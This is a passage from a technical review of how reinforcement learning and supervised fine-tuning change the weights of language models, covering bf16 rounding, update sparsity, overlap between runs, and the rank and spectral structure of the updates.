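- **Changing the learning rate.** Zhu and colleagues raised it, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky saw the same effect within single runs. As the learning rate rose from zero during the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% as Adam's averages settled.

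Learning rates in reinforcement learning can't go much higher. Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$.

### Why the steps in SFT add up

SFT changes more stored weights than reward and preference training partly because it usually has a higher learning rate. Tülu 3, for example, used a rate ten times higher for SFT than for DPO.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, found that after one pass through the data, SFT had moved the weights in every layer much further than reinforcement learning had. In a companion experiment on discarding parts of the update, they gave both methods the same learning rate and amount of data. If they also used those settings when they measured distance, the learning rate can't fully explain the difference.

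The direction of the steps probably matters too. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The SFT value is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches of text, so it needs replication, but the difference between the two is very large.

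As a rough calculation, a weight that takes $n$ steps of size $\eta$ in one direction moves $n\eta$, but if the direction of each step is random, it typically moves only about $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$. With random directions, the weight at 0.02 would need roughly 400 steps instead of 20 to cross half a spacing. The number of changed weights would also grow more slowly as a run gets longer. The steps in real reinforcement learning can't be entirely random, or the model wouldn't improve, but if most of them cancel and leave a small consistent push, the effect on the number of changed weights would be similar.

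This suggests that in-distribution data plays a different role from the one Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2025. Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size, so small gradients on familiar text don't necessarily mean small steps. But once a model fits a text well, the remaining gradient may be mostly noise that changes direction from batch to batch. None of these papers tests that directly.

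The optimiser also has a large effect. *Do We Need Adam?* repeated GRPO training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose step is the learning rate times the gradient. For Qwen3 8B, the share of unchanged weights rose from 91.3% with AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, to 99.99% with SGD. The average score on six benchmarks was almost the same, at 55.6 with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. Unlike Adam, SGD doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with tiny gradients, so far fewer weights move enough to change their stored values, even though SGD needed a much higher learning rate. Both runs trained on the model's own answers, so the source of the data can't explain this difference.

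### The dispute over what sparsity means

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe about 20% of the weights in the PRIME run as consistently updated, another 8% as having updates that cancelled out, and the remaining 70% or so as "untouched" throughout training. "Untouched" is almost certainly wrong, because it rests on comparisons of saved checkpoints, which don't show updates too small to appear in bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky found gradients for nearly every weight, and *SparseRL-Sync* found changes in nearly every master weight. Those were different runs, but nothing about PRIME suggests it would leave 70% of the master weights unchanged.

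Zhu and colleagues attribute the sparsity to an optimisation bias. They think reinforcement learning makes larger changes in some parts of the network and tiny ones elsewhere, and that bf16 hides the tiny ones. They argue that precision can't be the whole cause, because their software keeps the optimiser's state in float32, where small updates in the same direction would add up until they became visible. As evidence of a bias, they show that separate runs change many of the same weights. Rounding would also produce some of that overlap, because small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily in every run.

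Miahi and Belilovsky think rounding at low learning rates is enough to explain why a single step changes so few weights. They also tested whether this sparsity depends on fresh on-policy data by reusing each set of sampled responses for up to 32 optimiser steps. More than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step. But responses a few dozen steps old are close to what the current model would produce, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar data.

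Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32. Performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared, so they attributed the sparsity to bf16. Its disappearance is expected with dense gradients, because float32 can record almost any update. The identical performance suggests that the tiny changes bf16 failed to record made little difference to what the models could do.

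These accounts are mostly compatible. Rounding explains why a weight that has moved slightly keeps its stored value, and a bias, if it exists, would help explain which weights move further. Only the claim that training leaves most weights untouched conflicts with the measurements.

### A bound on the size of one update

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the small updates: each step of on-policy training changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, and this limits how far the weights can move. For a small update $\Delta$ to weights $\theta$,

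$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change of the weights in each direction. Suppose the divergence is at most $K$ and the sensitivity is at least $\mu>0$ in every direction that the update can take. Then $\tfrac12\mu\|\Delta\|^2$ is at most about $K$, and so

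$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

up to a correction that vanishes as $K$ approaches zero. The same limit holds for the change in any single matrix. Making $K$ a hundred times smaller makes the largest permitted update ten times smaller.

The proof assumes that $K$ is small and that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights (with three continuous derivatives). The assumption about $\mu$ is harder to check. Some weight changes, such as those that rotate the residual stream, leave the outputs unchanged, so $\mu$ would be zero if updates could go in every direction. The bound holds only if updates avoid such directions, and Zhu and colleagues don't measure $\mu$ for a real model.

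They argue that $K$ is small by treating each update as a fit to a target distribution, which is a reference distribution reweighted towards high rewards. If the update fits that target as well as the model can, the new model is, to leading order, no further from the current model than the target is. A real optimiser step moves only part of the way towards that best fit.

For algorithms without a KL penalty, the argument relies instead on ratio clipping, which discourages large changes in the probability of any token. Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence could reach 0.22 per token, or more than 200 for a 1,000-token answer. The argument gives a tighter limit for small steps, but this partly assumes the small changes it is meant to explain.

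The bound applies to a single step, and steps can accumulate over a run. In a DAPO run that Zhu and colleagues tracked, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily. The bound also limits the length of the update but not the number of weights that change. It would hold equally for an SFT step with the same $K$ and $\mu$, so it distinguishes the two methods only if SFT steps change the output probabilities more.

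### On-policy data and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found stronger evidence for a link between on-policy data and changes in behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Across dozens of hyperparameter settings, GRPO improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere, while SFT models with similar scores on the new task lost much more of their earlier ability. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

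The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A quadratic curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification network. The small network's task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity, so each image had several correct labels. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels required the smallest divergence, and a network trained on them with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. In both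 experiments, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned rather than the algorithm used to train it.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the smaller divergence: it samples from the current model, and it pushes down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate these:

| Method | Samples from the current model | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
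|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | yes | no | low |
| SimPO | no | yes | high |
| SFT | no | no | high |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, much like the filtered SFT run that left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. So on-policy data, rather than negative examples, seems to reduce forgetting.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. Keeping only its correct samples raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A teacher who always gives the less likely correct answer is just as accurate, but copying that teacher requires a divergence of $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

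Shenfeld and colleagues prove a more general version: among policies that are always correct, policy-gradient training converges to the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. The theorem requires a finite set of outputs, a reward of either 0 or 1, and a convex family of policies (any mixture of two policies in the family must also belong to it). Neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition. The theorem also uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the reverse of the divergence that best predicted forgetting. In the small network, this reverse divergence predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

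Measures of weight change did much worse in that network. The sum of absolute changes explained 34%. The spectral norm, the most that a change in a matrix can stretch any input vector, and a distance weighted by the Fisher matrix each explained 58%. This counts against the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues in 2025 that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities because it updates fewer parameters. But the detailed comparison comes from a three-layer network, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

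## Which layers and matrices change

Reinforcement learning changes all of a model's layers and large matrices to a similar degree. Published rankings of the matrices contradict each other, but the differences they rank are mostly small, and the order depends on the measure of change used. Only the normalisation weights stand out in nearly every count, and rounding can explain much of that.

### Attention, MLP and vocabulary matrices

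Mukherjee and colleagues plotted update sparsity for each layer and matrix type in a DPO run and a PRIME run. The large matrices all had similar sparsity, but the normalisation weights hardly changed.

Runwal and colleagues made a finer count with their 1% rule and found that, in IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, RL after mid-training changed 5.7% of the value weights and 5.6% of the attention output weights ($W_O$), but 4.4% of the query weights. They infer that RL mainly adjusts what a model reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. These figures barely conflict with the flat plots of Mukherjee and colleagues, because expressed as sparsity they range from 94.3% to 95.6%.

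The second model in that study, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B, replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state. RL again changed a larger share of the value weights (8.5%) and attention output weights (7.2%) than of the query or key weights (5.5% each). The share was far higher in the small convolutions inside the Mamba layers, at 17.4%. The embedding and unembedding matrices ranked differently in the two models. RL changed 7.3% of their combined weights in Nemotron-H but only 2.4% in Granite, where they were the most stable of the large matrices.

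In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on about 91,000 school-level mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on answers from DeepSeek R1, and compared 20 checkpoints from each run. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, whereas in Granite these were the attention matrices that changed least. SFT made much larger updates than GRPO overall and also changed the middle-layer MLPs more.

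| Training and model | Measure | Most changed | Least changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PRIME (Mukherjee and colleagues) | moved by more than $10^{-5}$ | no clear leader | normalisation |
| RL, Granite 3.3 8B (Runwal and colleagues) | moved by more than 1% | value, 5.7% | normalisation, 1.2% |
| RL, Nemotron-H 8B (Runwal and colleagues) | moved by more than 1% | Mamba convolution, 17.4% | Mamba state parameters, 0.0% |
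| RL, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, one layer (Zhu and colleagues) | bitwise | value, about 64% | attention output, about 54% |
| GRPO and SFT, OLMo 2 7B Instruct (Rajani and colleagues) | size of the update | query and key | no ranking |
| Mid-training, Granite 3.3 8B (Runwal and colleagues) | moved by more than 1% | MLP gate, 98.3% | normalisation, 11.9% |

The percentages for the 1.5B model are estimates derived from the chance overlaps that Zhu and colleagues list for the seven large matrices of that layer. The attention output matrix ranks last among those seven but close to first in Granite.

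### Why the rankings differ

The 1% rule mostly counts weights that are close to zero. Runwal and colleagues repeated their count for Granite with other thresholds, and the share of weights that RL changed was 5.0% at a threshold of 1%, 2.5% at 2%, 1.0% at 5% and 0.5% at 10%. Doubling the threshold halves the count. This is what happens when the distance a weight moves has nothing to do with its size. For a threshold $\tau$, the share is then roughly

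$$\text{share changed}\approx\frac{2f(0)\,\overline{|\Delta w|}}{\tau}$$

where $\overline{|\Delta w|}$ is the average distance moved and $f(0)$ is the density of weights around zero. A matrix can therefore rank high because training moved it further or because it contains more tiny weights. The lead of the value and attention output matrices could come from either, so it is weak evidence that RL prefers them.

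A measure of the size of the change has a different problem. If every weight in Llama 3.1 8B moved by the same amount, the norm of the weight difference would be 1.9 times as large for an MLP matrix as for a query matrix, because the MLP matrix has 3.5 times as many entries. Dividing by the norm of the original weights removes this effect, but makes a matrix with small weights look as if it changed more.

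A high threshold can make a modest difference look absolute. Suppose the changes to attention and MLP weights both follow a bell curve, and are typically 30% larger in attention. At a threshold of five times the typical MLP change, the share of attention weights that pass would be about two hundred times the share of MLP weights. A list of the most-changed weights could then consist almost entirely of attention weights, even though the MLPs had changed nearly as much.

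Which matrices change most seems to depend on the training stage. Mid-training moved Granite's MLPs by 33% of their original norm and its attention matrices by 18%. In Nemotron-H the figures were 29% and 23%. The larger movement of mid-layer MLPs under SFT in OLMo 2 fits the same pattern. RL did not follow this pattern in Verma's 14B run, where the attention weights moved slightly further than the MLP weights relative to their size. Training on text the model didn't generate may depend more on the MLPs, but the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

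The comparison by Rajani and colleagues also has an important confound, the learning rate, which they point out. GRPO worked best at about $10^{-6}$, while SFT needed about $5\times10^{-5}$. This fifty-fold difference would make the SFT updates larger everywhere, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the extra movement was concentrated in the MLPs.

Rounding might explain the difference between the GRPO and SFT runs. Both trained in bf16, and if the software kept no float32 master copy of the weights, updates too small to change a bf16 value would be lost to rounding instead of accumulating. An SFT step could then change weights up to about 0.02, but a GRPO step could change only those below roughly 0.0004, so a map of the weights changed by GRPO would mostly show where the smallest weights are.

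*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes RLHF as changing attention weights so that they route signals through existing MLP neurons. The counts above don't support that as a general claim, since RL changes the MLP matrices at about the same rate as the attention matrices.

The size of a matrix's change also doesn't establish how much the matrix matters. Rajani and colleagues froze the MLPs to see whether this would protect factual knowledge, but the results were inconclusive. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copy individual heads and MLP neurons from a tuned model into its base model and measure the effect.

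### Differences between layers

No study here finds that RL leaves a block of layers unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were similarly sparse from the first layer to the last. Runwal and colleagues found that both mid-training and RL spread their changes over the whole network, with some variation. In Nemotron-H, the size of the change depends more on a layer's type than on its depth. It alternates from layer to layer because each of the 52 layers is a Mamba, MLP or attention layer.

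A larger weight change in a layer doesn't necessarily produce a larger change in its activations. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) compares two versions of SFT, Vanilla-SFT and T-All, in a 28-layer model. For each layer, it reports the relative norm of the weight difference and how far the hidden state at the last prompt token moved relative to its original size. In every layer, T-All changed the weights more than Vanilla-SFT but shifted the hidden states less.

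Runwal and colleagues also compared activations, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The score is 1 when two sets of hidden states arrange the inputs the same way relative to one another, apart from rotation and scale. For three models, the score between the mid-trained and RL versions was above 0.998 at every layer.

Mid-training had a larger effect, and the layer where it was strongest depended on the model and the text. In Granite the score was lowest at the last layer, where it was about 0.63 on mathematics questions and 0.89 on Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1 8B it was lowest at layer 29, on ordinary web text. In Nemotron-H it fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 on mathematics questions, then recovered to 0.75 by the last layer. The weight changes were spread much more evenly across the layers.

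### Normalisation weights

Adam's steps don't grow with the size of a weight, so rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. A typical weight in a large matrix might be 0.02, but normalisation weights start pretraining at 1 and often remain much larger.

Neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0039 apart just below 1 and 0.0078 apart just above it. A stored weight of exactly 1 has to fall by about 0.002, or rise by about 0.004, before the file shows any change. In the RL runs of Runwal and colleagues, the learning rate started at $5\times10^{-7}$ and declined linearly over 1,000 steps. Even if a weight took a full step in the same direction every time, it would move by only

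$$\tfrac12\times1000\times5\times10^{-7}=0.00025$$

This is an eighth of the smallest visible change. On this estimate, no stored weight above 0.125 could change during the run, whatever the gradients were. The 1.2% of Granite's normalisation weights that moved by more than 1% must have been below about 0.025.

So rounding is enough to explain why normalisation weights near 1 appear unchanged in this run, and we can't conclude from the count that RL doesn't update them. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their own DPO and PRIME models with the same peak learning rate as this run, so rounding probably explains much of what they saw too.

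Mid-training is a better test because its learning rate peaked a hundred times higher and it ran for 25,000 steps, so rounding should hide much less of the change. Yet only 11.9% of Granite's normalisation weights moved by more than 1%, compared with about 98% of the MLP weights. Adam's equal-sized steps could still account for much of the gap. If the steps pointed in random directions, a weight would typically move by about 0.005 over the run. That would change a weight of 0.02 by 25% but a weight of 1 by only 0.5%, so most normalisation weights would stay under the 1% threshold.

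In Nemotron-H, however, mid-training changed 61.3% of the normalisation weights by more than 1%. Smaller normalisation weights or steadier gradients could explain the difference from Granite, but the published counts don't distinguish between these explanations. The absolute changes in the float32 master weights, listed by parameter type, would show which is right.

Rounding may explain why RL changed 0.0% of the parameters that control how quickly the state of a Mamba layer decays and updates. Runwal and colleagues instead take this as a sign that RL preserves the priors built into the architecture. But these parameters are often larger than 1 in magnitude, so small updates would be rounded away. Mid-training changed 97.5% of them, which shows that they can change when training is longer and the steps are larger.

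### Whether separate runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues measured overlap as the share of weights changed in one run that also changed in another. For two sets of changed weights $A$ and $B$,

$$o_1=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Two DPO runs started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with different random seeds, and each changed 36.7% of the weights. If the second run had changed a random set of weights, $o_1$ would have been 36.7% on average, but it was 60.5%.

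Zhu and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in at least one. If the runs change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights independently, a share $pq$ changes in both, and the expected value is

$$J=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

For $p=q=0.6$, this gives $0.36/0.84\approx0.43$. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of layer 13, the average overlap between runs was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The other large matrices in that layer had overlaps between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 44% of the weights changed in both runs of a pair, compared with 36% expected by chance.

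Both papers treat the excess over chance as evidence of structure in the pretrained model. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a partly transferable subnetwork, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the excess to the optimisation bias they describe. But the chance baseline assumes that every weight is equally likely to show a change, whereas rounding makes changes more likely to show in the same small weights in every run.

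A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a change shows up when a weight moves by more than a fixed fraction of its size. Suppose also that the weights and their movements follow bell curves centred on zero, and that movements are independent of the weights and of movements in the other run. The share of weights that change in both runs is then

$$p+q-1+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cos\frac{\pi p}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi q}{2}\right)$$

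If each run changes half of the weights, a third of all weights change in both runs, compared with a quarter under the usual chance baseline. This model does not make any part of the network more likely to change than another.

The table compares this estimate with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues. Where one run changed fewer weights than the other, the table gives the share of that run's changed weights that also changed in the other run.

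| What differed between the runs | Measured overlap | Chance | Estimate from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 63% |
| Training data | 67.1% | 36.7% | 83% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 75% |

For the 1.5B model, the same calculation gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.55, close to the 0.58 that Zhu and colleagues measured. The estimate is rough because real weights don't follow an exact bell curve, and the $10^{-5}$ tolerance leaves out some changes to small weights, which probably lowers the measured overlap in the last two rows. Still, rounding alone could produce overlaps of about the size that both papers report. Zhu and colleagues also found that the changed weights included more low-magnitude weights than chance predicts, which must be true if rounding explains the overlap.

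A fairer test would group weights of similar magnitude before comparing runs. If two runs still changed the same weights within each group more often than expected by chance, rounding couldn't be the reason for the overlap.

Overlap also doesn't show whether two runs changed the same weight in the same direction. Runwal and colleagues compared directions for two mid-training runs, one on mathematics and code and the other with science added. The cosine between the two weight differences was 0.52 in Granite and 0.62 in Nemotron-H, so the runs had moved the weights only partly in the same direction, though almost equally far. The embedding and unembedding matrices had the highest cosines, 0.82 to 0.88, while the other groups lay between 0.48 and 0.64. This agreement is substantial, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero, but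 the two runs also shared much of their training data.

They also found that RL changed nearly the same share of the weights in each matrix type with or without mid-training, with differences of at most 1.8 percentage points. They call RL's weight changes identical regardless of starting point, but similar shares don't show this, because two runs could each change 5% of a matrix and change entirely different weights.

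Qi and colleagues compared SFT and RL updates in the coordinates of the base model's singular vectors. When RL followed SFT, its update was nearly at right angles to the SFT update, or pointed slightly against it. The updates were substantially more aligned when SFT and RL started separately from the same base model.

### Stripes in the weight matrices

Zhu and colleagues also mapped how many of the five RL runs changed each weight in layer 13. The maps show stripes that run along rows in the query, key and value matrices and down columns in the attention output matrix.

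Each stripe of either kind corresponds to one coordinate inside an attention head. In the usual file layout, one row of the query matrix contains all the weights that compute one number in one head's query. One column of the attention output matrix contains all the weights that carry one number from a head back to the residual stream. RL therefore makes more visible changes to the weights for some head coordinates than for others.

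The pattern appears early in training. In a single run on the same 1.5B model, Zhu and colleagues compared the share of weights that had changed in each row and column after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. More weights changed as training continued, but the peaks and troughs stayed in the same places, both between heads and within them. The pattern was much weaker across the columns of the query matrix and the rows of the attention output matrix. They saw similar stripes in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B after RL.

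Scattered rounding effects wouldn't produce stripes, so the changes follow some structure in the model. That structure could be in the gradients, as Zhu and colleagues think, or in the sizes of the weights, because a row with unusually small weights would show more changes in every run. Comparing the stripes with the average weight size in each row and column would help distinguish the two explanations.

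### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pretrained weights determine where changes appear. Before training, they rewrote two layers of Qwen3 4B Base so that they computed the same function with different weights.

One method rotates the value and attention output matrices. An attention head uses these only through the product $W_VW_O$. For any rotation matrix $R$, where $RR^\top$ is the identity,

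$$(W_VR)(R^\top W_O)=W_VW_O$$

The rotation changes nearly all the individual weights in the two matrices but leaves the head's output unchanged. The other method renumbers the attention heads and reorders all four attention matrices to match. Zhu and colleagues applied both methods to layer 20 and only the rotation to layer 25.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the weights that RL changed in the model with two rewritten layers against those it changed in a run from the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the rewritten layers and stayed high in the others. Two runs from the original model overlapped heavily in every layer. The researchers call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

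The experiment shows that the location of visible changes depends on the numbers in a layer, not just on the function it computes. But rounding would produce the same result. For example, rotating two weights of 0.0300 and 0.0001 by 45 degrees turns them into about 0.0213 and 0.0211. This removes the tiny weight, where almost any update would have been visible. Adam complicates the result further because it scales each weight's step separately, so rotating the weights changes the course of training even when the model's function stays the same.

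Renumbering the heads moves their weights to different positions in the file. Even if RL changed exactly the same weights as before, a position-by-position comparison would miss the match unless the heads were first put back in their original order. Restoring that order would be a useful check, because the overlap should return under both explanations. But it can't distinguish between them, because renumbering preserves the size of every weight and the rest of the model's structure.

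## Sparse, low-rank and spectrum-preserving changes

Researchers describe post-training's weight changes as sparse, low-rank or spectrum-preserving. These properties are independent, though they are sometimes discussed as if one implied another. For example, adding 0.01 times the identity matrix to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is a sparse change, since it affects only 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries, but it has full rank. Adding 0.01 to every entry is a rank-one change that isn't sparse. Rotating the matrix leaves its singular values unchanged but alters almost every entry, usually by a full-rank difference.

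### Singular values and rank

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of the singular value decomposition of $W$ takes the component of an input column $x$ along an input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i\ge0$, and places the result along an output direction $u_i$. The sum of these results is the output $Wx$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The singular values are the matrix's spectrum, and the directions with the largest values are its principal directions.

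The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Computed values are rarely exactly zero, so in practice researchers count those above a small tolerance, which gives the numerical rank. Measures of effective rank give weak directions less weight. A common one is the stable rank:

$$\frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.1 has rank 100 but a stable rank of 1.01.

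Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight differences from DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO had, on average, 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank in four models. They conclude that RL changes a small set of weights that spans almost everything a matrix can represent. But nearly any matrix has full rank unless its entries are constrained. If a random fifth of the entries in a large matrix change by random amounts, the change almost certainly has full rank. Even if training added a rank-one update, saving the result in bf16 would round each entry separately, which would normally give the difference between the saved weights a much higher rank.

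Stable rank, a measure of effective rank, is more informative. Qi and colleagues report average stable ranks between 11 and 89 for the changes that RL or DPO made after SFT, and between 11 and 382 for the SFT changes. In eight of the ten model chains with both steps, the later step's changes had the lower stable rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise would have a stable rank of about 1,000, so the RL and DPO changes are concentrated in relatively few directions, though far more than one.

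The measured rank of an update can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on the measure used. *KiRA* (2026) reports an effective rank of 342 to 505 for full fine-tuning updates on language tasks, using an entropy-based measure that counts many weak directions. The stable ranks across its language and vision tasks are only 2 to 20. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) can likewise call RL updates low-rank while Mukherjee and colleagues call them nearly full-rank, because an update with a few strong directions and many weak ones fits both descriptions.

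*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers an explanation for this shape, based on RL with robot-control models. Over many updates, a consistent signal builds up faster than random noise, but the noise spreads over many more directions. On one set of tasks, the full update had a median stable rank of 3.4, yet it took 43 to 138 directions to capture 95% of its squared size. On another set, it took 2,364 to 3,311. The runs on the first set used float32, so bf16 rounding can't have produced the weaker directions in their updates.

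### Whether RL avoids principal directions

Zhu and colleagues measure in three ways how far training disturbs the pretrained matrix. Principal angles compare the leading directions before and after. If $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$ hold the first $k$ output directions of the old and new matrix, the angles satisfy

$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}\big)$$

and the same formula with $V$ covers the input directions. All the angles are zero if the two sets span the same space. The normalised spectral shift compares the singular values themselves:

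$$\text{NSS}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

The last measure concerns individual weights. Zhu and colleagues rebuild each matrix from only its $k$ largest parts and call the positions with the largest rebuilt entries principal weights. They then compare the share of principal weights among the weights that RL changed with the share in the whole matrix.

Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated the principal directions and left the singular values nearly identical, whereas SFT rotated the directions and shifted the values much more. RL also changed principal weights less often than expected by chance. The same patterns appeared in models trained as agents and in models trained with DPO and SimPO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's geometry steers RL updates away from principal directions, while SFT updates concentrate on them.

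The size of the updates could explain much of this contrast. A standard inequality says that the singular values, taken together, can't move further than the matrix does:

$$\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2\le\|W_+-W_0\|_F$$

Dividing by the norm of $W_0$ shows that the relative spectral shift is at most the relative change in the weights. An RL step with a relative change of 0.002, in any direction, therefore can't shift the spectrum by more than 0.2%. The rotation is also limited, because the sine of the largest principal angle is at most $\|\Delta W\|_2/(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})$, where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the change. Zhu and colleagues use both inequalities, together with their KL bound on the size of a step, to explain why RL preserves the spectrum. But the inequalities also hold for SFT, and the limits they set are looser there only because SFT's updates are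 larger.

Rounding in bf16 could explain the low overlap with principal weights, just as it could explain the overlap between runs. Entries that are large in the rebuilt matrix tend to be large in the original, and bf16 rounds away small changes to large weights. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap fell further, which rounding would also cause.

They have better evidence from training runs in which they froze part of a 1.5B model. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

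| Weights that RL could change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| all | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| the principal half | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| the other half | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| small weights (59% of the total) | 56.7 | 57.8 |

Training only the principal half worked worst, as their theory predicts, but it trailed the other half by just 1.5 points. Rounding may also have contributed to this gap, because it delays the effect of updates to large weights.

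### Uniform scaling and matched rotations

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and with reasoning models trained on DeepSeek R1's long answers. They found that post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values in a matrix by about the same factor. The factor was 0.90 to 0.91 for all seven matrix types in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B Instruct, and averaged 0.996 or higher for most types in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the reasoning models, the singular values of the attention output matrices grew by 36% to 41%, while those of the other matrices stayed within about 5% of their original values.

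He and Cao also found that the input and output directions rotated together, and they summarise both patterns as

$$W_{\text{post}}\approx(U_{\text{base}}Q)(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the common factor and $Q$ is a rotation that both sides share.

To test the scaling, He and Cao replaced the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's singular values with the base model's, all multiplied by 0.9. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 85.1% to 85.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. With singular values from a different pretrained model, both scores fell to zero. To test the rotation, they put the base model's output directions back into the attention matrices but kept the new input directions. Both scores again fell to zero, then recovered when they applied the input directions' rotation to the output directions.

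He and Cao regard the matched rotation as a basic regularity of post-training, but almost any small change to a matrix would produce it. Let $P_{ij}=u_i^\top\Delta W\,v_j$, which measures how strongly the change connects input direction $j$ to output direction $i$. Let $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ be the small angles by which directions $i$ and $j$ mix on the output and input sides. To first order,

$$a_{ij}-b_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j},\qquad a_{ij}+b_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}+P_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i}$$

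If the two singular values are 1.00 and 0.99, the denominators are 1.99 and 0.01 in magnitude. The shared rotation is half the sum of the two sides' angles, so it is typically about 100 times as large as the difference between them. Large matrices have thousands of singular values close together, so their singular directions rotate easily, with the two sides rotating together.

This also explains why restoring only one side ruined the model. Doing so matched inputs with the wrong outputs, which would damage the model whatever had caused the rotation. He and Cao's comparison with a separately pretrained network is inconclusive because that network's weights differ far more from the base model's than the post-trained weights do. Random noise of the same size as the post-training change would be a better control.

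### Reshaping, rotation and routing

Qi and colleagues describe the change itself in the base model's coordinates, so that they can later add parts of it back and see which ones carry the new behaviour. They start from the base matrix $W_0=U_0\Sigma_0V_0^\top$, keeping only as many directions as the matrix's smaller dimension, and collect the numbers $P_{ij}$ into a matrix:

$$P=U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

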